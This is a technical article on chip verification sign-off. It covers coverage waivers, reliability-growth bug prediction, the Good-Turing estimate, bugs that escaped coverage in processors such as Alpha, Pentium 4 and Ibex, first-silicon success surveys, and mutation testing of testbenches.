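A waiver should explain its reason in enough detail for a reviewer to disagree with it. "Hard to reach" is not enough because it gives the reviewer nothing to check. Some waivers in Ibex's V1 checklist have similarly little explanation, although they apply to tasks rather than coverage items. The developers waived a review of the test plan with a note that it would happen at V2, and waived a check of the testbench code without a note.

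Tool-generated waivers need a different kind of review. Yang (2022), in *[sysrst_ctrl, dv] Add UNR exclusions*, added a 1,118-line file to OpenTitan, listing code in one block that a tool had found unreachable. The file records who generated it and when. Reading it line by line would be tedious and probably not very effective, so a reviewer would do better to check the tool's assumptions and a sample of the results.

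Such files go out of date, so OpenTitan's checklist requires engineers to regenerate the list and review it again at V2S. Some security tests inject faults into the circuit, and these can reach code that no normal input reaches. Engineers must also put back any security blocks they left out of the coverage count to pass V2.

At V2, reviewers examine the exclusions along with the test plan and the coverage results. The reviewers include the block's designer, one or two fellow verification engineers, the chip's design and verification leads, and a security architect. The designer knows best which situations the logic can reach, and under OpenTitan's guide, designers are expected to take part in closure. But a designer who misread the specification may approve an exclusion because of the same misreading, so someone else needs to check the exclusion against the specification.

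The engineer who maintains a block's verification can propose moving it to the next stage by editing a text file, and other contributors can object before the change takes effect. Final sign-off is more formal. OpenTitan's Technical Committee makes that decision and may appoint reviewers to examine the code and confirm that the tests are complete and that the team has covered or waived every code coverage item.

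### Why a falling bug rate can mislead

None of these criteria can be used to estimate how many bugs remain. For that, teams have long looked at the number of new bugs found per week, which tends to rise as testing gets going and then fall as bugs become harder to find. Intel used this rate alongside cycles and coverage to judge the Pentium 4's readiness, but the rate is easy to misread on its own.

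The weekly bug count can fall because the team is doing less. Tired engineers take longer to diagnose failures, and some may be on leave or busy with another deadline. Failing tests then pile up without anybody turning them into bug reports. A count of undiagnosed failures would reveal this backlog. Having fewer computers to run tests can also lower the bug count. If a team finds 20 bugs in 10 billion cycles one week and 10 bugs in 5 billion the next, the weekly count has halved, but the rate is still two bugs per billion cycles.

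Plotting bugs against cycles corrects for the amount of testing but not for stale tests. A generator that keeps using the same settings eventually finds most of the bugs those settings can expose, and the curve flattens even if many bugs remain elsewhere. This seems to have happened at O'Connor's start-up before its chip came back with an unusable feature. A team can check by changing the settings. If the new settings immediately expose a batch of bugs, the old curve mainly reflected what the old tests could find.

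### Predicting bugs with a reliability-growth model

In *Design Reliability* (1998), Malka and Ziv of IBM tried to replace intuition about the curve with statistics. They used software engineering's reliability-growth models, which assume that a product fails less often as engineers find and fix its bugs. They applied these models to two PowerPC designs, using only the bugs that random simulation found.

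| | Processor A | Processor B |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A complete processor | The execution units of another processor |
| Period | 8.5 months | 8.5 months |
| Simulated cycles | 68 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Bugs found | 719 | 236 |
| Best-fitting model | Musa-Okumoto | Goel-Okumoto |

They first checked whether reliability was really improving, with a test named after Laplace. If the bug rate is constant, the discoveries should be spread evenly over the testing period, and their average time should be near its midpoint. For n bugs found at times tᵢ during a period of length T, the usual formula is

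u = (average of tᵢ − T/2) / (T × √(1/(12n))).

A value below about −2 means the bugs came disproportionately early, so the rate is falling. If 100 bugs are found in 10 billion cycles, at cycle 4 billion on average, u is −3.5, which is clear evidence of improvement.

On Processor B, the trend reversed between 200 million and 500 million cycles, and bugs started to appear faster. Malka and Ziv found that engineers had begun testing a major function at that time. The rate rose because the tests had reached a new part of the design, not because the design had got worse. A change in the bug rate is therefore hard to interpret without a record of what the team changed.

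To predict future bugs, they compared three models. The Goel-Okumoto model assumes a finite number of bugs and a discovery rate that falls exponentially with time. The Duane and Musa-Okumoto models set no limit on the total. In the Musa-Okumoto model, each discovery lowers the rate by the same proportion. If μ is the expected number of bugs found so far, the rate is

λ = λ₀e^(−θμ),

where λ₀ is the initial rate and θ determines how much each bug lowers it. The rate is also the slope of μ over time, and solving that equation gives

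μ(t) = (1/θ) × ln(1 + λ₀θt).

The mean time to failure, here the average number of cycles until the next bug, is 1/λ = 1/λ₀ + θt. It grows linearly with t, so a team that has already tested for a long time must roughly double its total testing to double the time between bugs.

Malka and Ziv describe the models in words and do not give the fitted values, but their predictions for Processor A imply them. At the start, the average wait for a bug was about 5.2 million cycles, and θ was about 0.0061, so each bug lowered the rate of finding bugs by around 0.6%. After 105 billion cycles, the mean time to failure should be 0.0052 + 0.0061 × 105 = 0.646 billion cycles. The expected number of bugs by then is ln(646/5.2)/0.0061, or about 790.

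They made the prediction at 68 billion cycles and checked it three months later, at 105 billion:

| | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total bugs found | 789.6 | 794 | −0.6% |
| Bugs found since the prediction | 70.6 | 75 | −5.9% |
| Mean time to failure (million cycles) | 646 | 620 | +4.2% |

The error in the total looks tiny mainly because the team had already found 719 of the 794 bugs when it made the prediction. The other two rows are fairer tests, and their errors of 4% to 6% are still impressive for predictions made three months ahead.

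The result depended heavily on choosing the right model. At 120 billion cycles, the three models gave these forecasts for Processor A:

| Model | Total bugs | Mean time to failure (million cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| Goel-Okumoto | 756 | 4,300 |
| Musa-Okumoto | 810 | 750 |
| Duane | 886 | 355 |

In the published table, the labels of the first two models appear to be switched. The formula and fitted values above give about 812 bugs and 737 million cycles for Musa-Okumoto. The longest forecast wait is twelve times the shortest. A statistical test of fit favored Musa-Okumoto for Processor A, but none of the models fitted the full record for Processor B. Two fitted after Malka and Ziv dropped the first 500 million cycles, which ran before the new function had stabilized. They report no later check of Processor B's predictions, so the evidence for accuracy comes from one design.

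The models also can't show when tests have gone stale. They extrapolate from the past record on the assumption that the same kind of testing will continue, so a long period without new bugs looks like reliability even if the tests have stopped exercising new situations.

The predicted failure rate is also not the one that customers will see. Malka and Ziv point out that random tests stress a processor much more than normal use does, so one test cycle is equivalent to many ordinary cycles, but they don't know how many. The difference is important because a 1 GHz chip runs 10 billion cycles in ten seconds, and by their model Processor A would need about 1.6 trillion cycles of testing to reach a mean time to failure that long. That is 24 times what the team had run in eight and a half months.

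### Estimating events that no test has produced

A different statistic, the Good-Turing estimate, can show whether the tests are still reaching anything new. Alan Turing devised it during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If N₁ kinds of event occurred exactly once in N observations, the estimated chance that the next observation will be of an unseen kind is N₁/N.

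If any given one of the N observations had come last, it would have been new only when no other observation was of the same kind. That is true of N₁ of them, so N₁/N is a good guide to the chance that the next observation will be new.

The fine version of the packet FIFO's cross has 71,295 possible combinations of level, packet size and rate. If an engineer records the combination for one randomly chosen packet from each of 50,000 tests, and 600 combinations appear exactly once, the chance that the next recorded packet will bring a new combination is about 600/50,000, or 1.2%. Over the next 1,000 tests, the engineer should expect around 12 new combinations. The engineer records only one packet per test because neighboring packets arrive when the FIFO is at similar levels, so they are not independent.

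The 98.8% estimate is a share of the packets this generator makes, so the share of combinations the tests have produced could be much lower. If the generator strongly favors a few packet sizes, most combinations may still be missing, but each is so unlikely that together they account for only 1.2% of packets. And if a constraint stops the generator from making packets longer than 1,500 bytes, the estimate excludes those packets completely.

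The Good-Turing estimate is therefore most useful for deciding what to do next. A high estimate means running more seeds will keep producing new situations. If the estimate and the bug rate are both close to zero, the team should change its tests before drawing conclusions about the design.

### What a clean run establishes

Soak testing is the item that most directly concerns failures. If each test failed with a probability of 3/n or more, the chance of n independent tests all passing would be less than 5%, by the same arithmetic that gave the waiting times for rare bins. A team that sees all n tests pass can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

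At OpenTitan's 40,000 tests a night, the week of clean regressions that V3 requires would amount to 280,000 tests. If they all passed, the bound would be 3/280,000, or about one failure in 93,000 tests. If a customer's chip went through the equivalent of one test every second, a fault at that rate would still appear about once every 26 hours.

Lowering the bound much further is impractical. To show a failure rate below one in a billion, the same computers would have to run three billion tests without a failure, which would take 205 years.

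The bound covers all bugs together, including ones nobody has thought of, and doesn't depend on a list of bins. But it holds only if the tests all come from the same generator and run on the same RTL, so a team that fixes a bug partway through has to restart the count. The checkers must also be able to detect any failure. The bound applies only to the mix of situations the generator produces. If the packet FIFO almost never fills during the tests, 280,000 passes provide very little evidence about how it behaves when full. Coverage helps by showing whether the passing tests reached the situations that matter.

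### Weighing the remaining bugs against delay

In principle, a team should stop testing when the bugs that more testing would catch are expected to cost less than the delay. Malka and Ziv suggest using their predictions this way, by combining the expected bug rate after release with the cost of those bugs and of a late product.

For one more week of testing, the rule is to continue while

b × q × C > D.

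Here b is the number of bugs the team expects to find that week, q is the chance that one of them would otherwise cause serious trouble after tapeout, C is the cost of that trouble and D is the cost of a week's delay.

The prediction for Processor A was 70.6 bugs in three months, or about 5.4 a week. Suppose serious trouble costs $20 million and a week's delay costs $1 million. If q is 2%, another week saves about $2.2 million, so the delay is worthwhile. If q is 0.5%, it saves only $540,000, and the team should tape out. The saving equals the cost of the delay when q is about 0.9%.

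Few teams could tell whether they are above or below 0.9%. Of the four inputs, the bug record helps to estimate only b. To find q, a team would need to know how often a bug found in harsh random tests would have affected a customer, and whether software could have avoided it. C ranges from almost nothing for a bug with an easy workaround to the cost of a recall. D depends on competitors and customers as much as on engineers' salaries. A company could estimate some of this from earlier projects, but each new design differs from the last, and serious escapes are too few to give a precise average.

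The cost of missed bugs isn't a simple sum either, because one respin can repair several. If the team already expects a respin, leaving another bug in the design may cost little extra. With first-silicon success at only 5% in the 2026 survey, many teams are in that position, and some plan for it. OpenTitan made engineering samples of Earl Grey before the production version, and its *Earlgrey PROD M2* records that blocks with no major changes since the samples had already reached V2S. Malka and Ziv recommend tying each tapeout to a level of reliability, such as being able to start the processor's operating system. An early chip only has to work well enough for engineers to test it, and it runs far faster than any simulation.

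For the production tapeout, a fixed threshold has the practical advantage of being harder to relax than the calculation. A manager who wants to release the chip can easily argue for lowering q from 2% to 0.5%, but will find it harder to explain why a project that agreed on 95% should now accept 90%.

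## Bugs that escaped despite high or full coverage

A coverage threshold is useful for sign-off only if designs that meet it have few serious bugs left. There is little evidence on whether they do, because companies rarely publish a design's coverage alongside the bugs found later. Of the six cases in the table, only the packet FIFO is recorded as having had 100% coverage, and its bug never reached silicon. The Alpha bugs did reach silicon, but Digital published no overall coverage figure for that chip.

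| Case | Why the tests missed it | Coverage on record | Where it turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet FIFO | No test filled, emptied and refilled the buffer | 100% code and functional | Simulation, before tapeout |
| Ibex memory protection | The bug needs one kind of instruction just before a permission matters | High, not full | Formal proof on the RTL |
| Codasip L31, 15 bugs | Mostly unusual timing and events | None | Formal proof on the RTL |
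| Alpha 21164 bypasses, three bugs | Rare timing, in one case only with certain cache settings | No overall figure | Prototype chips |
| Pentium 4 multiplier | Very rare operands | High, not full, at tapeout | Formal proof, before tapeout |
| Alpha 21164 cache timing | The checker was broken | No overall figure | Prototype chips |

### Sequences that no test produced

Semiconductor Engineering's *Bug Escapes And The Definition Of Done* describes a block containing a packet FIFO. The team crossed ranges of the FIFO's occupancy with packet size and other attributes. After a few months, the block reached 100% code and functional coverage. An engineer then plotted the occupancy over time for a full regression and saw that every test followed a similar curve. No test had made the FIFO overflow, emptied it and made it overflow again. The engineer wrote a test that did this and found a bug.

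The article comes from Vtool, which sells the plotting tool, and it doesn't explain what the bug was. But the gap it describes is plausible, and the 66-bin model of a packet FIFO has the same gap. Suppose each test fills the FIFO once, drains it and ends. Together, many such tests can hit every level, every possible cross bin and both transition bins. If a flag stays set after the first overflow and corrupts data only at the next one, all the tests will pass with 100% coverage.

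An engineer could add a bin for "full, then empty, then full", but it's harder to know which other sequences to add. With five occupancy levels, there are 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 sequences of three levels in which no level immediately repeats, and 5,120 such sequences of six. The plot helped because the engineer could notice a missing pattern without having listed it beforehand.

In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) translated the official instruction set description into a form that a formal tool could read, then proved that the processor's memory reads and writes always match that description. Most of their work concerned CHERIoT-Ibex, Microsoft's variant of Ibex with extra memory protection, but they applied the same method to ordinary Ibex and found a bug that also depended on later events.

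Software controls Ibex's memory protection by overwriting special registers, or by setting or clearing selected bits in them. By the time a change takes effect, the core has already fetched the next instruction and checked it against the old settings, so it should discard that instruction and fetch it again. When software cleared bits in some of these registers, Ibex did not discard the next instruction, which could then run even if the new settings forbade it.

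A coverage model could easily miss this bug. If it put all three ways of changing a register in one bin, a test could fill the bin without clearing any bits. Even a separate bin for clearing bits would fill whether or not the change affected the next instruction. To expose the bug, a test has to clear bits in the right register so that this changes the permissions of the instruction that immediately follows.

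Ploix and colleagues don't consider the bug a significant vulnerability, partly because they don't know how often software would change the settings this way. They present it as evidence that their method can find bugs in "production-ready code". Ibex is well tested and has high coverage, but it hasn't yet reached full closure, so the bug doesn't show what full closure would have missed.

The roughly 30 bugs they found in CHERIoT-Ibex are weaker evidence about coverage, because the design was still immature and ordinary simulation would have found some of them. One bug does show how a designer's assumption can hide a sequence of events. Every pointer in the design carries limits on the memory it can access, and no program may widen them. The bug appeared if a program jumped outside its limits, the memory was slow to respond, and an interrupt arrived before the core had reported the error.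 The core then saved the out-of-range address without checking that the pointer's compressed limits were still valid, which could widen those limits.

The designers had left out the check because they believed the core would always catch the bad address earlier. A verification engineer who shared this belief would have no reason to create a coverage bin for the case, and might exclude it as impossible.

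The proofs didn't cover debug mode or memory bus errors, and they didn't establish that multiplication and division give correct results. Another group found a bug in the bit-manipulation instructions, which Ploix and colleagues had switched off in the configuration they verified.

SemiWiki reports that Codasip, which designs processor cores for other companies' chips, used formal verification to find 15 bugs in its L31 core that simulation had missed. One bug made the core execute the same instruction more than once under a particular combination of delays. Another let an undefined instruction corrupt the branch predictor, the logic that predicts which instructions will run next. SemiWiki is summarizing Codasip's own paper and gives no coverage figure, so the simulation may have been far from complete.

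### Combinations that nobody measured

Digital's first Alpha 21164 chips could start the operating system and run ordinary applications. Engineers still found several bugs in these prototypes, but Digital fixed them before shipping any chips to customers.

Three of the bugs involved bypasses, shortcuts that let data skip its normal path through the chip under very specific timing conditions. The bypasses were unrelated and in different sections of the chip, which suggests a general gap in the testing. Kantrowitz and Noack write that they would have noticed the gap if they had specifically checked coverage of bypasses. The reference model omitted bypasses for simplicity, so the team relied on hand-written tests for them.

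One of the three bugs occurred only with 32-byte cache blocks and with the external cache at speed setting 4, 5 or 6. A team could cover every pair of these conditions and still miss it, as these three tests show:

| Test | Bypass used | Block size | Speed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 32 bytes | 7 |
| B | Yes | 64 bytes | 4 |
| C | No | 32 bytes | 4 |

Test A uses the bypass with 32-byte blocks, test B uses the bypass at speed 4, and test C uses 32-byte blocks at speed 4. These tests cover each pair of conditions, but no test combines all three.

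Kantrowitz and Noack conclude that teams need to cover larger combinations of conditions to find such gaps. A team can't cover every set of three conditions, but it can choose a few that matter. If the external cache had ten speed settings, crossing the three bypasses with the two block sizes and all ten speeds would take only 60 bins, but it is hard to know before tapeout that the bypasses need this coverage.

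### Operands that random tests almost never choose

The Pentium 4's multiplier bug appeared only with certain data values, and only when the processor was in its "round up" mode. Reading from the low end, each operand's first 1 had to be followed by at least fourteen 0s. The positions of those two 1s, counting from zero, also had to add up to 54.

Random operands meet this condition about once in 5 × 10^20 attempts. If every one of Intel's 2.384 × 10^11 simulated cycles had multiplied a new random pair, the chance of hitting the bug at least once would have been

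2.384 × 10^11 / (5 × 10^20) ≈ 4.8 × 10^−10,

or about one in 2.1 billion. The real chance from random operands was lower still, because most cycles did other work.

Intel's tests had missed just over 10% of the unit-level conditions, but hitting those probably wouldn't have exposed this bug unless one of them described the same pattern. A more natural coverage model would cross the four rounding modes with the two values of the rounding bit, giving eight bins that ordinary multiplications would soon fill.

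Different random operands could have made the bug easy to hit. An engineer who suspected trouble with numbers that contain very few 1s could have had the generator make 68-bit operands with a 1 in the top position, a 1 in one other random position and 0s everywhere else. Of the 67 × 67 = 4,489 possible pairs of these operands, 51 meet the condition, so tests in "round up" mode would hit the bug about once in 88 multiplications.

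But the engineer would have to guess which kind of number triggers the bug. This approach would have helped little with Centaur's adder bug, which affected exactly one pair of numbers.

Intel found the Pentium 4's multiplier bug through formal verification before tapeout, so it didn't escape. Formal proofs exposed more than 100 logic bugs in the chip, and Intel's engineers believed that no other work before tapeout would have found about 20 of them. They thought the multiplier bug and a carry error in the adder could also have survived testing on silicon. If either had, they expected a recall like the one in 1994, when Intel had to replace Pentium processors that got some divisions wrong.

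### A checker that did not work

Another bug in the Alpha prototypes mistimed reads and writes to the external cache by one clock cycle. Digital's team had written an assertion checker to catch this kind of error, but the checker didn't work properly. More coverage would not have caught the bug, since the tests had presumably produced the wrong timing many times.

A checker can also stop working after it has been correct for months. Of the Pentium 4 bugs whose causes Intel analyzed, 2.8% were in the assertions. Some assertions were wrong from the start or too strict, and others broke when a designer changed the logic, usually to fix its timing. An assertion that is too strict raises false alarms, so engineers soon notice it, but one that misses real errors can go unnoticed until somebody tests it or the chip fails.

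In Vtool's experience, a suspicious pass often means that the checkers missed a failure. For example, two tests might pass when nearly every other test with the same combination of settings fails.

### The late bugs on Banias

Intel's study of Banias classifies every RTL bug from the last six months before tapeout, so it is more informative than individual cases, which can't show how often coverage finds or misses bugs.

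Banias had 80 million transistors in 350 functional blocks, grouped into five clusters. The team began with random tests to remove as many bugs as possible. Around the middle of the verification period, when the bug rate was falling, it started to measure coverage and write tests for the holes. It tracked 1.3 million conditions. This work took an estimated 12% of verification staffing and led to about 15% of the new random tests.

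Gluska sorted the 360 late bugs as follows:

| Relation to coverage | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In a function outside the coverage model | 160 | 44% |
| Found before the function was stable enough to measure | 56 | 16% |
| In a case missing from the coverage plan | 37 | 10% |
| Found after improvements to a testbench or its checkers | 36 | 10% |
| Introduced by a late change or bug fix | 32 | 9% |
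| Found by analyzing a coverage hole | 19 | 5% |
| In a coverage hole that nobody had analyzed | 7 | 2% |
| Other | 13 | 4% |

Analyzing coverage holes led directly to 19 bugs, fewer than the Banias team had expected. Gluska reports no final coverage figure, so the project can't show what happens at full coverage, only where late bugs are found when a team has a very large coverage model.

More than half of them, 197 bugs, were in functions or cases that the model didn't include. The team could have hit all 1.3 million conditions without testing for any of these. Of the 197, 160 were in functions missing from the model, mostly features such as power saving and performance monitoring that the team had deliberately left until late. The other 37 are more worrying for anyone who relies on closure, because the team had measured coverage of those functions but overlooked the particular cases, and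 no coverage report would have shown them as holes.

Better testbenches and checkers exposed almost twice as many late bugs as analyzing coverage holes did. Late changes introduced another 32 bugs, and coverage collected before a change applies only to the old RTL. Intel saw the same problem on the Pentium 4, where 9.3% of the bugs it analyzed came from changes whose effects the designer hadn't fully worked out.

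The team missed the seven bugs in coverage holes because nobody had analyzed those holes. Together with the 19, they make 26 bugs that the coverage results could have led to. A team that treats the last few percent of coverage as a formality could miss bugs in the same way.

Of the 19 bugs, 17 were in a single unit called Steer-Decode. Coverage holes led to 22% of that unit's 76 late bugs, compared with two of 284, or 0.7%, in the rest of the chip. Steer-Decode was the most complex unit, and its verification was behind schedule throughout the project. The team therefore gave it only a basic cleanup with random tests and then measured coverage of a smaller set of risky features. Elsewhere, engineers mostly measured coverage of logic that their random tests had already exercised thoroughly.

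This suggests that coverage finds more bugs when a team applies it to complex logic that other tests haven't yet thoroughly exercised. But there was only one such unit, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the unit's complexity.

Gluska gives several reasons for the low total. Besides measuring well-tested logic, the team often made its coverage models too detailed, which distracted it from riskier features. Many test plans described conditions only in general terms, so engineers interpreted them differently and sometimes measured the wrong thing. The testbenches were also effective without coverage, and tests on the clusters found 62% of the project's RTL bugs.

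Gluska also argues that a bug count understates what coverage contributed. Analyzing coverage holes exposed faults in almost every cluster's testbench. Engineers had to study the design closely to define and analyze coverage, and almost all of them reported that this led them to write more creative tests. Coverage also gave the team more confidence in its random tests and helped it decide which resource-intensive simulations to drop.

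The strongest part of this defense is that the bugs were hard to find. Gluska judges that at least ten of the 19 would probably have escaped without coverage. Intel found "only very few" logic bugs in the finished silicon, so ten more could have greatly increased the number of escapes. Preventing those escapes may have justified 12% of the staffing. However, this estimate comes from the people who did the work, and Intel had no comparable project without coverage to test it against.

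The argument about confidence is weaker. Good coverage can justify confidence in the functions it measures, but it gave no information about the functions that contained 44% of the late bugs. A manager who looked only at the coverage grade could have felt equally reassured about both groups of functions.

### What first-silicon success says about coverage

Most chip projects measure coverage, yet the share that achieve first-silicon success has fallen sharply. Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* gives the figures for 2010 to 2020, and Siemens reports the later ones:

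| Survey | First-silicon success |
|---|---|
| 2010 to 2020 | 30–33%, except 26% in 2018 |
| 2022 | 24% |
| 2024 | 14.4% |
| 2026 | 5% |

Part of the decline between 2022 and 2024 may come from the survey's new recruitment method. According to Verification Academy, the method seems to have brought in more people responsible for whole systems, who may judge a first chip differently from engineers who verify one block. Some questions in 2024 also had unusually many missing answers.

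The further drop between 2024 and 2026, of more than nine percentage points, is probably too large to be explained by chance alone. Siemens EDA counts 320 participants in 2026 who worked on fixed-design chips, so 5% is about 16 people. The margin of error for a random sample of 320 would be about 2.4 points. Wilson Research Group had 597 participants in 2024, and if half of them worked on such chips, the margin would be about four points.

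A change in who answered the survey could explain part of the decline. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, written about the 2024 results, says the decline is especially steep among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own. The 2026 survey drew particularly many people who work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to verify.

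The mix of companies in the sample would have to change a lot to explain the whole drop. If experienced companies succeed 20% of the time and newcomers never do, the overall rate would fall from 14.4% to 5% only if the experienced companies' share of the sample fell from 72% to 25% in two years. A change that large is unlikely with the same recruitment method, so some of the decline is probably real.

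Even a real decline in first-time silicon success doesn't necessarily mean that verification has got worse. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, and that companies making advanced chips for their own use may budget for a respin. Matt Graham of Cadence adds that companies that used to make one chip every 18 months now make four or five a year without hiring enough people to match. They may use the same coverage methods but have less time to apply them.

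Many respins also have causes that functional coverage doesn't address. First-silicon success fell in 2018 even though functional and clocking flaws had become less common since 2012. Siemens attributed the fall to other problems, including signals that arrived too early or too late, voltage drops in the power supply and faults in circuits that mix analog and digital signals. Logic errors were the leading cause of respins in 2022, but SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* lists analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and manufacturing yield next.

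Changes to the specification can also undermine coverage. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, citing the 2024 survey, told Semiconductor Engineering that 70% of respins involved design errors due to such changes. If the team doesn't update its coverage model when the specification changes, the tests can reach 100% coverage by meeting outdated goals.

Other failures arise from interactions between parts of a system that separate teams have each verified. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* warns that coverage can close, formal properties can pass and software can start in an emulator, yet the product can still fail under real operating conditions. This is a fair criticism of closure as teams practice it, because an interaction that no team's plan covers is unlikely to have a coverage bin. But the study doesn't count how many respins happened this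 way, and Siemens cautions that it doesn't establish any single cause for the decline.

The surveys also can't distinguish a good coverage model from a poor one because, as Foster points out, a project with a poor model could still say it used functional coverage. Siemens' *Conclusion* (2022) compared FPGA projects that had let a serious bug into production with projects that hadn't. The projects without such a bug tended to use more verification techniques, a statistically significant difference. This is modest evidence for those techniques, although teams that adopt them may also have more experience or money.

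Fairer evidence would compare each project's coverage at tapeout with the logic bugs later found in its silicon. An engineer writing for Vtool similarly suggests counting how many faulty first chips had reached 100% code and functional coverage, and expects the answer to be "quite a lot". That is only an impression, and no published survey gives a figure.

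## Checking that the testbench would notice a bug

Before tapeout, engineers can check whether their tests would catch a bug by deliberately putting bugs into the design and seeing whether any test fails.

### Activation, propagation and detection

A test finds a bug only if it makes the faulty logic produce a wrong value (activation), the wrong value propagates to a signal that the testbench monitors, and a checker detects it and fails the test. Brownell, in *Who's Watching the Watchmen?*, an account of verification at the chipmaker Analog Devices, points out that code and functional coverage measure only activation. They can overstate even activation, because a faulty line can run and still compute the right value.

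Suppose the packet FIFO reports its free space, or zero while it is busy, and the designer typed a plus sign instead of a minus:

```systemverilog
free_slots = 16 + level;   // should be 16 - level
status     = busy ? 0 : free_slots;
```

The signals `free_slots` and `status` are five bits wide, so they hold values from 0 to 31, and 32 wraps around to 0.

| Test | `level` | `busy` | `free_slots` (right / actual) | `status` (right / actual) |
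|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 16 / 16 | 16 / 16 |
| B | 16 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 11 / 21 | 0 / 0 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 11 / 21 | 11 / 21 |

Tests A, B and C run both lines, take both outcomes of the choice, and try the FIFO empty, partly full and full. None of them gives a wrong output. In tests A and B, the faulty sum is right by coincidence, and those are the two levels an engineer would most want to try. In test C the sum is wrong, but `busy` masks the error. Only test D brings the error to the output, and a checker will catch it there only if it compares `status` with the expected 11. A checker that checked only the order of the packets would pass all four tests.

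### Following a possible error to an output

In 1996, Devadas, Ghosh and Keutzer proposed counting a line as covered only if an error on it could have reached an output. *OCCOM* (Fallah, Devadas and Keutzer, 1998) presented an efficient way to compute this. The simulator tags the value that a line assigns. The tag stands for a possible error, and its sign shows whether the wrong value would be too high or too low. The simulator then follows the tag through the logic, using the signal values from the ordinary run. At an AND gate, a tag on one input passes if the other input is 1 and stops if it is 0, because a 0 fixes the output at 0. If the tag reaches an output, the line counts as covered.

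In test C, the tag on `free_slots` stops because `busy` selects the constant 0. Line coverage would count the faulty line as covered after this test, but observability-based coverage would not. In test A, the tag reaches `status`, so the line counts as covered even though the test doesn't expose the bug. This happens because the tag stands for any error on the line, while this fault causes no error when the FIFO is empty.

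Jiang, Liu and Jou (2007), in *Observability Analysis on HDL Descriptions for Effective Functional Validation*, object that a tag can only be observed or unobserved, though the size of an error often matters. If the FIFO gave a warning when fewer than three slots were free, and 11 were free, an error would have to lower the count of free slots by at least nine to trigger the warning. Lisherness, Lesperance and Cheng, in *Mutation Analysis with Coverage Discounting*, raise the more basic problem that these metrics measure whether an error can reach a checker but not whether the checker is any good.

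For the same tests, observability-based coverage can't exceed line coverage, and it can be much lower. Experiments with inserted faults give an idea of the gap. In the worst cases at Analog Devices, Brownell found that as many as 30% of the faults were in code that the tests ran but had effects that never reached a checker.

### Inserting faults and counting the ones tests catch

Mutation testing measures activation, propagation and detection together. A tool makes a small change to the design, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and reruns the tests. Engineers call the changed design a mutant, and a test that fails because of the change "kills" it. *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of the testbenches in chip-design benchmarks, traces the idea to work on software by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward. For decades, mutation testing took too much computing to use on real chips. According to Electronic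 Design's *Mutation-Based Testing Technologies Close the “Quality Gap” in Functional Verification*, the start-up Certess pioneered a practical version in 2006 with its tool Certitude.

EEJournal's *More Than A Zen Thing* explains what a surviving mutant means, using an example in which the tool changes "or" to "and" in a design. If every test passes with either operator, the tests don't show that "or" is correct, and the original "or" might itself be the bug.

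Certitude first makes a copy of the RTL with a switch for each fault. It runs every test once with all the faults off and records which tests run the code at each fault. Then it turns on one fault at a time and runs the relevant tests, shortest first, until one fails or none are left. Lisherness and colleagues used it on a serial port and on a processor, both open-source designs:

| Result | Serial port | Processor |
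|---|---|---|
| Faults inserted | 1,588 | 9,027 |
| Disabled as untestable or uninteresting | 309 | 844 |
| Not activated | 7 | 1,188 |
| Not propagated | 106 | 1,267 |
| Not detected | 33 | 2,641 |
| Detected | 1,133 | 3,087 |

The mutation score is the share of usable faults that the tests detected. For the serial port it is 1,133 / (1,588 − 309), or 88.6%. The score is also the product of three rates:

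- activated: 1,272 / 1,279 = 99.5%
- propagated, if activated: 1,166 / 1,272 = 91.7%
- detected, if propagated: 1,133 / 1,166 = 97.2%

The processor scores only 37.7%, and the same three rates are 85%, 82% and 54%. The 54% means that its tests missed almost half of the faults whose effects had reached its outputs, so its checker needed the most attention.

The serial port had more than 99% functional coverage, but two of its filled bins were nearly worthless. Both covered loopback, a mode in which the port sends data back to itself. Several tests used loopback, including three written specifically for it, but none checked that the right data came back, so they would have passed even if the designer had never implemented the feature.

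Lisherness and colleagues found these bins by comparing coverage with and without each fault. If a fault stops a bin from filling and the tests still pass, the bin no longer counts. On the processor, this removed 652 of the 2,091 filled bins. One cause was that the checker searched the output for a single "pass" value, while one test printed a lot of data and did little checking of its own. After the researchers made the checker compare the whole output, 127 bins counted again. The mutation score rose by less than one percentage point, so the score alone would have made the repair look unimportant.

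### A checker that nobody had switched on

Analog Devices already required 100% code and functional coverage when it adopted Certitude, and its engineers expected to find few problems. Over a year and a half, they used the tool on more than ten projects and found weaknesses in every testbench.

The first was for a block that generates memory addresses in a signal processor. The team chose it because they had verified it as thoroughly as they knew how, with full coverage and weeks of clean regressions. Certitude soon inserted a fault on an output pin that only one instruction uses, and no test failed, although an engineer had written a test and a checker for that pin. The checker had never run, because someone had copied the statement that enabled it from another part of the testbench and never changed it to the right instruction. Once the statement was fixed, the checker found no bug in the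 design. The Alpha 21164's team had learned about its own broken checker only from a bug in prototype chips.

Brownell describes several weaknesses that recurred across projects. Some output pins had no checker but counted as covered because they toggled. Most testbenches applied reset only once, at the start. Many checkers confirmed that an action happened when it should, but not that it didn't happen at other times. A clock that ran all the time instead of only on request would pass such a check.

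At sign-off, Analog Devices allows no unactivated or undetected faults without a waiver, and requires that fewer than 10% of faults fail to propagate. Teams often waive the 10% limit. If the schedule is tight, they apply the rule on undetected faults only to faults on the connections between modules. They usually allow two weeks for the whole exercise, so the schedule partly determines when mutation testing stops.

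### Computing time and mutants that no test can kill

Suppose a team has F faults, T tests of s seconds each, and M machines. An ordinary regression takes Ts/M seconds. Mutation testing takes Fs/M seconds if the first test run on each fault catches it, and FTs/M seconds if every test runs the faulty code and none catches a fault. In Brownell's example, with 10,000 faults, 200 tests of 30 seconds and ten machines, the regression takes 10 minutes and mutation testing takes between 500 and 100,000 minutes (69 days).

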